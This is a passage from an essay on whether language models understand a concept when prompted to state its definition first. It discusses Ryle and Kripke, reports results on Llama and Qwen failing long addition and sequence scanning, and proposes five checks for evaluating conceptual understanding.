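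Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that people can act on what they know without first considering it, so the regress never starts. This defends ordinary knowledge well, but it doesn't help define-first prompting, which makes the model state the rule as a separate step and then apply it, as Ryle described.

The ABAB poem shows how the regress arises. Someone could add "don't choose a word that doesn't rhyme" to the prompt, but GPT-4o would have to apply that sentence too. At some point the model has to do something correctly without further instructions, and that ability has to come from its weights.

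More text can still help. Breaking a definition into checks can replace a step that the model does badly with ones it does well, and the regress stops at steps that the model does reliably.

Saul Kripke's argument, in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, asks what makes a rule the rule that it is. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers below 57, and someone asks for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

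x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both rules. If you say that "plus" means counting two heaps together, the sceptic will ask what makes "count" mean counting and not something that also changes at 57. Any explanation uses words that could have a deviant meaning. As Barman and colleagues summarise it, Kripke's answer is that a community's practice of correcting its members decides which answers count as right. They point out that a model tested on a benchmark has no such community correcting it, only a fixed record of past judgements.

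The potemkin framework avoids this problem by assuming that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Without that assumption, no finite set of questions could be a keystone, for people or for models.

### A rule that works until the sequence gets long

Barman and colleagues tested whether language models have this trouble in practice by asking Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. In one condition, they also told it to assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no on reaching a counterexample. This rule improved its answers on short and moderately long sequences, but on longer ones accuracy collapsed even with the rule. They describe this result without giving accuracy figures.

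Their addition prompt set out a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit from the right. After each step, the model had to write down what remained of each number, the digit to carry, and the answer so far. The procedure is the same for numbers of any length. Each accuracy below comes from 100 problems.

| Model and prompt | 5 digits | 35 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with the procedure | 90% | 39% |
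| Llama 3.1 70B, with the procedure | 82% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, asked only for the sum | Not stated | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B, asked to reason step by step | Not stated | 14% |

Barman and colleagues interpret such collapses as the kind of rule-following failure that Kripke's argument would lead us to expect. They argue that a system that had learned the rule should apply it to longer problems or get worse only gradually.

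But Kripke's sceptic makes no prediction about length. The doubt about "plus" applies equally to one-digit sums and to people who never make mistakes. People also get long sums wrong, and nobody concludes that they meant "quus". A quus-like finding would be a model that consistently followed a different rule beyond some length. The study reports wrong answers but no such rule.

Accumulating mistakes can also cause a steep decline. If a model has the same small chance of a mistake at every digit, a 90% success rate on 5 digits implies 0.9⁷, or about 48%, on 35. Qwen3-32B scored 39%, not far below that. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama, which scored 0%, so accumulating mistakes can't be the only cause of its failure.

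Other results in the study suggest a processing limit. The researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of up to 20 digits and then tested it on numbers three or four digits longer. It got none right. With a better way of tracking which digits line up, but no added information about how to add or carry, it got 34.2% right. The researchers acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to add them.

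But a shortage of room can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt let the models write out every step. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the procedure. Across all lengths, it removed the used digits almost perfectly but got the carry right only 49.4% of the time, about what it would have scored by always writing the same digit. Asked for 55,900 + 40,560, it added a zero to its running answer at every step and then gave the correct total, 96,460. It evidently got the total some way other than the procedure it wrote out.

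This failure is closer to Ryle's problem than to Kripke's, because the model had the rule and enough space to apply it but did not. Ryle's argument explains why having the text could not guarantee success, but not why this model failed where others might succeed. The researchers had also switched off Qwen's built-in thinking, and current systems can run a short program to add numbers of any length.

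For scanning, the obvious test is to have the model write "still yes" or "now no" after each number. If it then handles much longer sequences, the original failure was mainly a processing limit. Barman and colleagues did something similar with small models trained from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers. Models trained on the intermediate states were reliable on longer sequences than models trained only on answers, but their accuracy still collapsed as the sequences got longer still.

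### Four borderline cases

Before identifying a rhyme scheme, a student always says the rule aloud: the first line must rhyme with the third and the second with the fourth. She then gets it right, even on poems she has never seen, but she fails if her teacher forbids her to speak. She still has all the abilities Hills describes, because she chooses, states and applies the rule herself. Her understanding is slow and depends on speaking, much as most people's long division depends on paper.

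Suppose a clerk sorts parcels using a card from his employer that defines "perishable goods". He handles unusual parcels sensibly but can't remember the definition when he loses the card, so he understands the definition without having memorised it. A second clerk gets the same results on ordinary parcels out of habit and never reads the card. The employer could tell them apart by changing the card, for example to exclude frozen food. Only the first clerk would then sort frozen food differently.

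If a company hides an instruction to define terms first, its users see a chatbot that seems to offer a definition before every classification on its own initiative. The answers would be the same if the users had typed the instruction themselves, so hiding it doesn't make the model's performance independent. The chatbot as sold, instruction included, may deserve credit that the model alone does not. Anyone who claims that "the model" understands something should say whether they tested it with or without the instruction.

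**A model learns to restate definitions without being asked.** The habit is in its weights, so there is no instruction to remove. The model resembles the student if it uses the definitions it writes. But it could also recite the definition of slant rhyme before every question about poetry and answer as it would have anyway.

The student and the trained model show that "without help" can mean two things. Researchers can stop asking the model for a definition, which tests whether it depends on someone else's prompt, or they can prevent it from writing one, which tests whether it depends on its own text. A model that fails the second test may still understand the concept.

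### Five checks

These cases suggest five checks, none of which is enough alone.

| Check | What passing would show | What passing would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal: remove the request for a definition | The model no longer needs the request | That it understands the concept, since it may have memorised answers or a habit |
| Transfer: test concepts that the training did not cover | It has learned something general about using definitions | That it understands each new concept fully |
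| Paired controls: include near-identical items to which the concept does not apply | It is not just leaning towards yes or no | That it tells the items apart for the right reason |
| Changed definition: alter a condition and see whether the right answers change | The answers depend on what the definition says | That the model could recall the definition, or notice that it was wrong |
| Coherence: have it define, classify, produce and correct examples | It has one stable reading of the concept | That the reading is correct |

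**Withdrawal** follows from the original idea of scaffolding, but it is informative only after training, because a model that was only prompted returns to its earlier performance when the prompt is removed. The model that Ying and colleagues trained kept part of its gain when it answered without writing anything first. Researchers also have to start a new conversation, because otherwise the model can still use definitions from earlier questions.

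**Transfer** to new concepts is a demanding test, and a model that fails it may still understand the concepts it was trained on, just as someone can understand chess but not bridge. The training studies found that gains often appeared only on exercises similar to those the models had practised, which limits claims about a general skill. Passing is convincing only if the new concepts were also absent from the model's earlier training, so invented terms are safer than familiar ones such as Nash equilibrium.

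Paired controls have the best record of catching false gains, as the car wash study showed, but a model can pass them by using a clue in the wording. If every false example in a test of slant rhyme is a perfect rhyme, a model could pass by rejecting perfect rhymes and accepting everything else. The test therefore also needs pairs that don't rhyme at all, such as "time" and "garden".

**Changing a definition** tests whether a model applies the definition it is given or relies on habit. As with the swapped codebook entries, the change has to look deliberate. A model that follows any definition, however absurd, also passes the test. Following the given definition is useful in a contract, where the parties can define a word as they like, but in botany or medicine a definition can be wrong.

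The idea of coherence comes from Hills's list of abilities that go together in someone who understands. DeepSeek-R1 was very consistent about psychological biases but often disagreed with the psychologists, so a test of consistency also needs an outside standard. A model that passes with its own text available but fails without it may be like the student who mutters.

A model could pass all five checks and still work quite differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf warn against treating that difference as proof that it doesn't understand. A model that adds numbers by a general method no human uses can still add, whereas a table of memorised sums gives no answer to a sum it doesn't contain. Passing all five checks wouldn't settle Kripke's doubt, because they cover only finitely many cases, but no test of a person would settle it either.
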